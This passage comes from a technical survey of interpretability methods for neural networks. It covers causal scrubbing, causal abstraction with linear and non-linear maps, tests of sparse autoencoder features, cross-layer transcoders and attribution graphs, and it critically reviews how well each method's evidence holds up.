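3. For every part outside the hypothesis, use the activation from any random input.
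4. Work backwards in the same way. If L supposedly receives a and b from separate parts, take one part's activation from a random input with a = 0 and the other's from a random input with b = 3.
5. Run the remaining computation on this patchwork and record the loss, which measures how bad the network's predictions are.

Researchers repeat this over many inputs and express the result as a share of the gap between the original network and a baseline whose outputs ignore the input:

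share recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

If the hypothesis were instead that L depends only on a, the replacement for L might come from (1, 8, 4). L would then hold 9 instead of 3, the output would be 12 instead of 6, and the loss would rise.

Redwood applied the test to the standard account of induction heads, in which the heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. In a small two-layer model, the simple version of this account recovered only part of the model's performance, and more detailed versions recovered more. Redwood's explanation of a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance also recovered only part of that model's performance. These results show that the networks use information the explanations leave out, but they don't make the explanations false.

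A wrong or useless hypothesis can still pass scrubbing. A hypothesis that every part depends on the entire input leaves nothing to resample, so recovery is 100%. Scrubbing tests claims that something is irrelevant, so it doesn't penalise a hypothesis for listing too much. It also can't distinguish between properties that always occur together, such as repetition and grammatical role in the ordinary IOI prompts, because hypotheses about either one permit the same replacements. The loss is an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as they can in an average faithfulness score.

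### When the map does the computing

DAS considers only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction contains no such limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, investigated what happens if the map between activations and variables can be any reversible function, with a separate function for each layer. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

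1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them, as one can with finite texts.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. In every layer, for every possible answer, some activations lead to that answer.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable one of its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
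5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. By the second assumption, a layer's activations identify the input, so some function of them gives the value of any variable in any algorithm, whether or not the network computes it. The map stores this value in one coordinate and everything else about the input in the spare ones. A swap then combines a new value with the old contents of the spare coordinates, often giving a combination that no ordinary input produces. The map must turn this combination back into activations, and many are available because ordinary inputs use only countably many points in the space. By the third assumption, some of the available activations lead to the answer that the algorithm requires, so the map can use those.

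Suppose an absurd algorithm adds three numbers by first computing v = a × b and then outputting v − ab + a + b + c. Without a swap, v and ab cancel, leaving the sum. Swapping v from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) gives 20 − 2 + 6 = 24. An unrestricted map can turn the combination of v = 20 and the input (1, 2, 3) into activations that make the network output 24. IIA is then perfect even though the network never multiplies, because the map does the multiplication.

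Even a rotation can do a mild version of this. Suppose the network has already computed the total, so that h₁ = (s + c)/√2, and no later layer uses h₂ = (s − c)/√2. The output is √2 × h₁. Swapping along (1, 1)/√2 still gives 12, because the component along this direction combines h₁ with the unused h₂ to recover s, which the network no longer uses separately.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory when a model has many more possible tokens than dimensions, although language models seem able to produce nearly all their tokens in practice. But the theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs. The fifth assumption also excludes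 untrained networks, so the evidence about those is only experimental.

### What flexible maps found

In their first experiments, Sutter and colleagues trained small networks to compute (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄), where each x is a list of four numbers. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm computes the two inner equalities and then compares them. With rotations, IIA was high in the early layers and dropped substantially in the third, which seems to show where the network stores the equalities. With a flexible non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated a location. The same kind of map also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights.

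IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map for one algorithm, which copies x₁ into a variable and computes the answer from that. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map, since x₁ seems to be recoverable from the activations. The maps people can train are therefore less powerful than those in the theorem.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on IOI. The algorithm outputs the name that occurs only once, and its single variable records whether the names appear in the order A, B … A or A, B … B. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but a non-linear map gave perfect IIA for untrained models of every size. The two smallest models scored lower after training than before.

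The largest model began to be able to do the task around training step 3,000. With the most complex map, which had eight layers, the model matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every step, even before training began. With simpler non-linear maps of one or two layers, the match became perfect only as training progressed. With rotations, the match came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and IIA roughly followed the model's performance.

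However, IIA was low when the test prompts contained names that were not in the training prompts. A map that had found where the network represents word order should work for any names, so much of the success in these experiments probably came from learning what the activations look like for particular names. The untrained models therefore show that a high IIA on familiar names is weak evidence, but they do not show that a match with a random network would pass a harder test.

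### Restricting the map

The theorem doesn't apply if only linear maps are allowed, and the Pythia results give some reason to think that rotations track what a model has learned. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, which may be false for some variables. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. They lean towards the linear view for IOI but say they can't justify the intuition formally. In some cases, rotations also gave a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn some of the task. Linearity also wouldn't make the explanation unique, since Méloux and colleagues found many algorithms that fit a tiny XOR network.

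Another approach is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, small models trained to predict a property from a network's activations, because a powerful enough probe can memorise the answers. They proposed remedies such as controlling for how much a probe can memorise and reporting accuracy together with complexity, but never agreed on how to weigh one against the other. Sutter and colleagues use the term "non-linear representation dilemma" for the equivalent problem in causal abstraction, where allowing only linear maps may miss real variables but allowing complex ones may produce variables that the network doesn't have.

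Testing on new inputs separates the two cases better, because a lookup table for familiar inputs doesn't cover new ones. For IOI, the test should use new names and ideally new sentence templates. A map that itself computes a general rule, such as multiplication, could still pass, so researchers should also check that the same map fails on a network that has not learned the task.

### Tests on systems with known structure

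Measures of explanations are hard to judge on language models because nobody knows the right explanation. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) used ten systems with known explanations, including a gas of simulated particles that obeys the ideal gas law, a transistor-level simulation of the MOS 6502 processor, and a transformer that Tracr compiled from a sorting program. For each system, they wrote a valid explanation and a map by hand, then damaged the explanation, the system or the map. A good measure should give the valid version a low error and the damaged version a high one.

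The researchers compared over thirty measures. Those based on matching outputs, correlations or shared information often missed the damage, while those based on interventions separated valid from invalid explanations most reliably. Six further cases contained subtle errors, most of which did not show up on ordinary runs. CAE in the table stands for causal abstraction error, a measure the researchers introduced. It is the average difference between the explanation's output after an intervention and the system's translated output after the matching intervention. "Full CAE" also perturbs the variables the explanation leaves out.

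| True system | Wrong explanation | IIA | CAE without left-out variables | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A resource r affects the final number of prey | r is irrelevant | Misses | Misses | Detects |
| y = m OR (a XOR b) | y = m; a and b are irrelevant | Misses | Misses | Detects |
| m = 2x, z = m + 3 | m = 3x, z = ⅔m + 3 | Misses | Detects | Detects |
| m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | y = 1.5m + 0.5 | Detects | Detects | Detects |
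| y = 1 if m ≥ 2; m is always 0 or 2 | y = 1 if m ≥ 1 | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | y = 3x + 2 | Misses | Detects | Detects |

The second row is a hidden backup that stays off on ordinary runs. The explanation omits this backup, and swapping m can't reveal the omission. In the third row, the system and the explanation both give z = 2x + 3, and they still agree when m comes from another input. Setting m directly to 6 exposes the difference, since the system then gives 9 and the explanation gives 7. But this error is partly a matter of units, because the explanation would be valid if the map multiplied the stored number by 1.5.

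The IIA results for the last two rows are puzzling. In the fifth row, the two rules differ only when m is 1. Swaps between ordinary inputs could never set m to 1, yet IIA detected the error. In the sixth row, swapping m changes the system's output but not the explanation's, so IIA should have detected the error, but it didn't. The benchmark's version of IIA may therefore differ from the usual one, and its score of two out of six may not apply to the usual version. The more general criticism still applies, because IIA compares only final outputs, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether the intermediate variables behave as the explanation requires.

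Thirty interventions were enough to detect most of the invalid explanations reliably. Rarer errors need more. In one test on the sorting program, the explanation was wrong only when the first token was the smallest, which happens once in ℓ sequences of length ℓ. Reliable detection took about 2.5ℓ interventions, or roughly 38 for a sequence of 15 tokens, and all the measures followed this trend closely.

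Méloux and colleagues are cautious about how far CAE solves the problem that Sutter and colleagues raised. CAE scores an explanation together with a given map, and a sufficiently contrived map could still pass. Requiring separate groups of neurons, perturbing left-out variables and intervening on several variables at once make this harder but not impossible. Only two systems in the main benchmark, a logic circuit and a gene network, had left-out variables to perturb. The only transformers were compiled ones, with explanations supplied by hand.

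### Whether two networks share an algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. If a small model and a large one use the same algorithm, researchers could study the small one and apply the result to the large one. Sun and Toneva consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

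Nobody can list every implementation, so their method, Congruity, samples some. It makes variants of each model by altering components outside the model's circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. It then compares a variant of the first model with another variant of the same model and with a variant of the second, and records which is closer. Closeness depends on how well a linear function can convert one network's activations into the other's. The method does the same starting from the second model. After n rounds, with s the number of comparisons out of 2n in which the model's own variant was closer,

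congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If a model's own variant is always closer, s is 2n and congruity is 0. If the two variants are equally likely to be closer, s is about n and congruity is about 1.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers they had written by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They used six algorithms, four that sorted the list and two that counted, and tested 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

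On IOI, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. But Sun and Toneva used the circuits from those studies to decide which components to alter, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. The two families also differ in architecture and training data, which could make their activations differ even if the algorithm were the same.

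The principle depends on restricting the map. If any reversible function were allowed, then by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, every network that met the five assumptions would implement every algorithm for its task, and all those algorithms would count as equivalent. Sun and Toneva allow only linear maps between activations, so sorting and counting remain distinct in their experiments. However, two networks that stored the same variables in non-linearly related ways could appear to use different algorithms.

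## Sparse autoencoder features: whether they are the network's own variables

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need to know which variables to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces candidate variables from the network's activations alone. Researchers developed SAEs to undo superposition by finding a separate direction for each feature.

An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer, usually many times wider than the activation it takes in. The hidden units are called latents. "Feature" still means a property that the original network represents. The two terms are kept separate because it is disputed whether latents correspond to features.

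encoder: z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

reconstruction: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

Here x is the network's activation, z lists how active each latent is, and σ is a function such as ReLU. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of directions. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises total activity, which pushes most latents to zero, and λ sets their balance. Some versions limit activity differently. TopK SAEs keep the k most active latents and zero the rest, and JumpReLU SAEs zero every latent below a learned threshold.

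The earlier example stores three features, A, B and C, in two numbers. When A and B appear together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). The table compares three ways to encode this activation, with λ = 0.1. The last uses an extra latent whose direction is (0.5, 0.87).

| Active latents | Reconstruction | Squared error | Total activity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.5, B at 0.5 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.35 |
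| A at 1, B at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| "A and B" at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

The second row recovers the true features, but the third has a lower loss. Training can therefore favour a latent for the combination of A and B if they appear together often enough, even though they are separate features in this example.

After training, researchers read the texts on which a latent is most active and label it, often with a language model's help. The loss has no term for what later layers do with x, so showing that the network computes with the latents requires separate evidence, even if they reconstruct the activations, are rarely active and have readable labels.

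### What the reconstruction leaves out

The usual check on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces an activation with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the rest of the model and measures how much worse its next-token predictions become. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues did this with eight SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). Zeroing the activation increases the model's loss, and they scored each SAE by the percentage of that increase its reconstruction avoided. The smallest SAE, with 768 latents, scored 91.5%, and the largest, with 98,304, scored 98.0%.

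A recovery of 98% is less complete than it sounds, because it is measured against zeroing the stream, which is a very low baseline. If a model's loss is 3 and zeroing raises it to 11, 98% recovery leaves the loss at 3.16. The model would then typically give the right next token about 15% less probability than before.

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct also has structure. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the error vector x − x̂, where x is the activation and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Depending on the SAE, a linear function of x predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in this vector, and usually between 70% and 95% of the variance in its squared length. Large SAEs made their biggest errors on the same tokens as small ones.

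Engels and colleagues then separated the linearly predictable part of the error from the remainder. As dictionaries grew, the remainder in the middle layers stayed about the same size, so larger SAEs won't eliminate it if the trend continues. An SAE trained on the remainder did worse and had less readable latents than one trained on the predictable part. Both parts increased the model's loss in proportion to their size, so the remainder affects the model's predictions.

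An incomplete dictionary can still contain correct entries, though, and SAE errors may not be unusually harmful. According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that these errors hurt the model's performance more than random changes of the same size. In follow-up studies, the difference disappeared when the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another.

More recent work casts doubt on the most common measure of reconstruction, explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of squared error to the variance of the activations. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that allowing more latents to be active in Qwen3-1.7B hardly changed explained variance but generally improved the model's predictions when reconstructions replaced its activations. *ReSAE* (2026) tested SAEs trained on what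 remains of the activations after subtracting a linearly predictable part. In Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones but preserved the model's predictions better when reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once.

The measure can also hide large errors. In the middle layers of many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values, called massive activations, at a few tokens. According to Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a single direction then holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly. If it holds a share w of the variance,

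unexplained variance overall ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained variance outside that direction

In Qwen-2.5-7B, about 99.9% of the activation variance lies along one dominant direction. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

### Different dictionaries for the same activations

A latent in a small SAE often splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three, including one for letters and one for digits. If latents were the network's own variables, we would expect SAEs of different sizes to agree on them.

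A related problem, absorption, makes a latent's label misleading. Suppose an SAE has latents for "animal" and "dog". Since every dog is an animal, the SAE can activate fewer latents by adding the animal direction to the dog latent and leaving the animal latent off whenever a dog appears. The animal latent still appears to mean "animal", but ablating it would not remove the information that a dog is an animal.

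Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that can't be divided further. To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Latents unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. One SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in the SAE with 768.

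A meta-SAE tests whether latents can be divided further. It is a second SAE, trained on the directions of 49,152 latents from an SAE trained on GPT-2, and it rewrites each direction as a sum of, on average, about four of its own 2,304 latents. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the labels of the pieces, GPT-4o-mini chose the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

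The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these decompositions are rough. They also don't show that the network represents Einstein as a compound. A network could compute with a single "Einstein" variable whose direction lies near those for "scientist" and "Germany". Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is reasonable for a practical tool, but a researcher who chooses a dictionary this way can no longer claim that it is the network's own.

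Even SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, learn partly different latents when they start from different random values. Delisle and Tan counted a latent as shared if another run contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The latents whose ablation did the most damage were shared less often than latents chosen at random. Across five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

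The cause is again the dominant direction. Suppose it is the first axis and the activation is (12, 0). One SAE can represent this with a single latent with direction (1, 0) and activity 12. Another can use two latents, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with activity 10, because their second coordinates cancel. The TopK objective favors neither as long as both fit within the limit on active latents. But in the second SAE, ablating the first latent leaves (6, −8), where the −8 appears only because the ablated latent no longer cancels it. In four models, removing only the part of each top latent outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage.

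To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Penalizing total activity also works, since the penalty in the example is 20 for the pair of latents and 12 for the single latent. In GPT-2, adding this penalty raised the shared proportion from 6.4% to 94.9%. The two Gemma models they tested did not have the problem.

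Even with the dominant direction removed, only 44% to 68% of all latents recurred between runs. The best reply is that the runs may have more in common than the match between individual latents suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), cited by Delisle and Tan, found that the spaces spanned by the latents largely recur and that the stable latents carry most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction.

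### Scores that random networks can match

An SAE can find readable latents even in a network that has learned nothing, which makes them weaker evidence of learned variables. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation, then used it to judge which examples had marked the tokens that activate the latent. More accurate judgements gave the latent a higher score.

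In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding in a trained network with a fresh random vector. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the method can give low scores. Random networks probably score highly because each token still has a consistent embedding. A latent that fires on one word is easy to label, even if the network does nothing useful with the word.

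The test doesn't show that SAEs find the same things in trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In trained networks, latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers, whereas in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few. The smallest random models also had relatively low explanation scores. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture learned computation in trained networks, but that a high average score can't establish it.

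In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained network and randomized part of the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with two variants. In one, the latent directions were fixed at random values. In the other, the directions could move during training, but their cosine similarity to their random starting values could not fall below 0.8. This second variant explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained SAEs, and its labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90.

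SAEs with limited movement also did as well as fully trained SAEs on a causal test, scoring up to 0.78 compared with 0.72 to 0.74. The test swaps latents between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo" to change the country the model outputs for Paris without changing the language it outputs.

However, these SAEs were only partly random, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any direction that training pushes it towards. With directions that could not move at all, explained variance fell to 58% and the causal score to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learning the directions did help. Learning them made no difference when the researchers used a single latent to detect a concept such as positive sentiment. Accuracy was 0.70 with fixed or learned directions, perhaps because some of the 73,728 latents will match a concept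 by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. They mixed 3,200 features into vectors of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents. Some features were much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. TopK did best, with 43%, and recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common. The features in the artificial data occurred independently, which is unlikely in a real network. The experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the true features, but it doesn't show that language-model SAEs miss the same proportion.

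### Matches that never fire

Researchers who know a feature's direction often count it as recovered if some latent points nearly the same way. But a latent's direction comes from the decoder, whereas the encoder determines whether the latent fires. In the July 2026 preprint *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal checked whether the two agree. He used a toy network that represents 22 features well in eight numbers, and trained one good SAE, with four latents active at a time, and one poor SAE, with 13. For each feature, he found the latent with the closest direction, presented the feature alone and ablated the latent. If the latent never fires for the feature, setting it to zero changes nothing, so it is causally inert.

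| Run | SAE | Features with a close match (similarity at least 0.90) | Inert matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Good | 22 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| First | Poor | 2 or 3 of 22 on average over three trainings | 17 of 22, close or not |
| Repeat | Good | 22 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Repeat | Poor | 18 of 22 | 3 of the 18 close matches |

Bal reports in the abstract that up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 standard were inert in the poor SAE, compared with 9% in the good one. But the 77% is 17 of all 22 features, and Bal identifies only one of those 17 as having passed. In the repeat, which removed sources of randomness from the training, the poor SAE's figure was 17%. Bal attributes the changed counts to the retrained SAEs having different weights. The good SAE's figure was 9% both times, but that is only two features.

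Those two features can be explained by how the toy network stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, such as +1 and −1 on the same axis. A latent that points towards +1 is positive for the first feature, but its input is negative for the second, so ReLU sets it to zero. Bal's similarity measure ignores the sign, so the latent counts as a nearly perfect match for both. A signed measure would have rejected every inert match in the repeat run. These cases therefore count more against an unsigned similarity score than against SAEs. Another latent might fire for the second feature but align slightly less closely with the axis.

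Bal tried the same audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and a lower matching threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match that met it, and one of those matches was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models. Absorption is better evidence that, in these models, a latent with a sensible label can fail to activate when its concept is present.

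### Features that lie on curves

An SAE describes each feature as a direction, with higher activation meaning more of the property. Some properties don't have this form, such as the days of the week, which language models can represent in a circle. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* collects more examples, including a loop for the months of the year.

Suppose a network represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle. An SAE can give each day its own latent and reconstruct every point perfectly with one latent active. But if the network computes "three days later" by rotating the point three sevenths of a turn, its variable is the angle. The seven latents identify the day but don't reveal the angle or the rotation rule.

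Goodfire describes something similar in a language model, where words that rhyme to some degree with "-ore" lie along a curve, from "door" through "car" to "wire". The SAE latents that reconstruct the curve have labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "Tokens starting with 'Mor'", and none of the 23 labels mentions rhyme. The curve is a simpler description, but the post doesn't report an intervention to test whether the model uses the curve when rhyming.

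A post by the company Goodfire reports an intervention on a toy model trained to predict images of a car in a valley. The activations for different car positions form a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hill. Moving it in a straight line between two positions produced garbled images, and sometimes the car jumped to another place. A direction can therefore describe activations well locally and still fail as a variable over its whole range. Goodfire is developing methods based on these curves, but its post also says that SAE latents are useful and that one can rebuild curves from them.

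### What ablating and steering a latent show

Researchers ablate a latent by leaving it out of the reconstruction or by subtracting its contribution zⱼdⱼ from the activation, where dⱼ is the latent's direction. If the output changes, later layers were sensitive to something in that contribution, but this doesn't show that the latent is one of the network's own variables. Removing the "Einstein" latent also removes whatever its direction shares with "scientist" and "Germany". Removing one of two latents that cancel each other creates an error that neither latent represents.

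Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction instead. For a small amount α, the gradient estimate used in attribution patching gives

M(x + αdⱼ) − M(x) ≈ α dⱼ · ∇M

This formula includes neither the encoder nor anything about how the network normally produces x. Steering has an effect whenever the direction overlaps with one that later layers respond to, even if the network itself never sets that direction to the chosen value.

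The two tests gave completely different results on Bal's opposite pairs. Ablating the shared latent had no effect on the second feature, because the latent was already off. Forcing the latent to a negative value raised the second feature's output 310 times as much as it moved the average of the others. The latent's direction therefore controlled the second feature very well, even though the latent never detected it.

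In a steering experiment on language models, He et al. looked for latents that were active while a Qwen3 model refused a harmful request, and report that adding selected ones could make the models refuse. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This is evidence that these latents' directions can produce refusals. To show that the model also uses them when it refuses without steering, researchers would need to find that the latents are active during ordinary refusals, that removing them prevents those refusals, and that swapping their values between prompts changes the answer as predicted.

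### Comparisons with simpler methods

SAEs could be useful without matching the network's variables, but then they should outperform simpler methods at some task. Their clearest advantage is in reconstruction. Delisle and Tan compared SAEs with principal component analysis, which describes data using the directions of greatest variance. With 64 active latents, SAEs reconstructed the part of the activations outside the dominant direction better than 64 principal components did, even when the components were chosen separately for each activation.

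Results on practical tasks are less favourable. On the MIB benchmark, SAE latents had no advantage over plain coordinates and did worse than distributed alignment search. Korznikov and colleagues cite 2025 work in which SAEs underperformed on downstream applications or generalised poorly to new tasks. In SAEBench, which covers more than 200 SAEs, better scores on the standard measures did not reliably lead to better practical performance.

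Some of these comparisons favour methods in which the researcher specifies what to look for. Distributed alignment search needs a proposed algorithm, and a probe needs examples labelled with the concept. An SAE needs neither, so it can yield a candidate feature that nobody had thought to test. The researcher still has to find out whether the network uses it.

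## Replacement models and mechanistic faithfulness

An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the network computes the next one. A transcoder models that computation for an MLP block. It has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict the block's output y from the block's input. Its loss is ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a penalty on activity, where ŷ is the prediction.

An SAE latent is typically a mixture of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing one latent's effect on another through an MLP block tends to give a huge circuit or one that holds only for a single input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders in 2024 because they avoid this problem by bypassing the neurons altogether.

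This introduces a new way to be wrong. A poor SAE may be hard to read, but it still describes the activations. A transcoder can predict the block's output accurately and compute it by different steps. A substitute is mechanistically faithful if it computes its output in the same way as the original, beyond giving the same output. (The faithfulness of a circuit is a different property, because a circuit consists of the network's own parts.)

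### Building a graph for one prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to explain single outputs of models built by the AI company Anthropic. Theirs is a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

ŷ at layer ℓ = sum over layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) zₖ

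Here zₖ gives the activations of the latents in layer k, and W_dec(k→ℓ) contains the directions they write at layer ℓ. Letting latents write to several layers shortens the explanation when a model repeats the same signal across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The CLT reduced this path to latents in layer 1.

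The procedure for one prompt is as follows:

1. Replace every MLP block with the CLT's prediction. The result is the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, save its attention patterns and normalisation factors, and hold the replacement model's at those values.
3. At each layer and position, add the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's prediction as a constant. This constant is called an error node.
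4. Draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the likely next tokens. The edge from node s to latent t is the activation of s times the weight that connects them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.
5. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

Freezing attention and normalisation makes the direct effects between latents linear, so each latent's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. The latents and edges form an attribution graph. Pruning the graph typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour.

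After step 1 alone, the replacement model only partly matches the original. With 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test prompts were ones that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher. Errors also build up from layer to layer. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that image classifiers gave results close to the original when transcoders replaced only late layers, but worse ones when they replaced all layers at all positions.

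After step 3, the "local replacement model" by construction matches the original exactly on that prompt. It would match even if the transcoder always predicted zero, because the error nodes would then hold the entire output of every MLP block.

### How much comes from error nodes

Error nodes have no inputs, so an explanation that reaches one stops there. To measure how often this happens, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, scale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1, and add up the influence along all paths. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the total influence of every node on every other is

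B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a latent and 20% from an error node, and the latent gets 75% of its input from the prompt's tokens and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the tokens, which here is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes, so here it is between 0.75 and 0.80.

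One published graph, for a sentence about examiner interviews being available "via telephone", has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. The replacement score means that about 39% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78 on the same prompt. Another prompt used scrambled spelling to request malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

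Later CLTs have scored as high or higher, though on different models and prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports 0.617 and 0.902 over 100 prompts for a CLT whose layers share one limit on active latents. A version with the same total limit but a separate limit for each layer scores only 0.04 and 0.008 lower.

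The replacement score is also higher for shorter paths. If every node gets 20% of its input from errors, a path of two steps keeps 64% of the influence and a path of four steps keeps 41%. Skipping two steps of the real computation would therefore raise a transcoder's score.

### A graph for 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, completes "calc: 36+59=". They grouped similar latents by hand into "supernodes". In the resulting graph, one path computes the last digit. Latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a lookup latent for that pair of endings, which feeds latents for "the sum ends in 5". Two other paths estimate the size of the sum with low and moderate precision, and one of their latents stands for a sum of around 92. Together, the three paths give 95.

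A single step cannot produce a latent for "the sum is 5", which explains the lookup step. A latent's input is a weighted sum, so its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. A latent that is on for the first two must therefore also be on for at least one of the last two, neither of which equals 5.

To test the graph, the researchers set each supernode in the original model to the negative of its usual value. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path and left the size estimates mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, when by the same reasoning it should have given 92. The evidence for two separate paths is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact account of the arithmetic.

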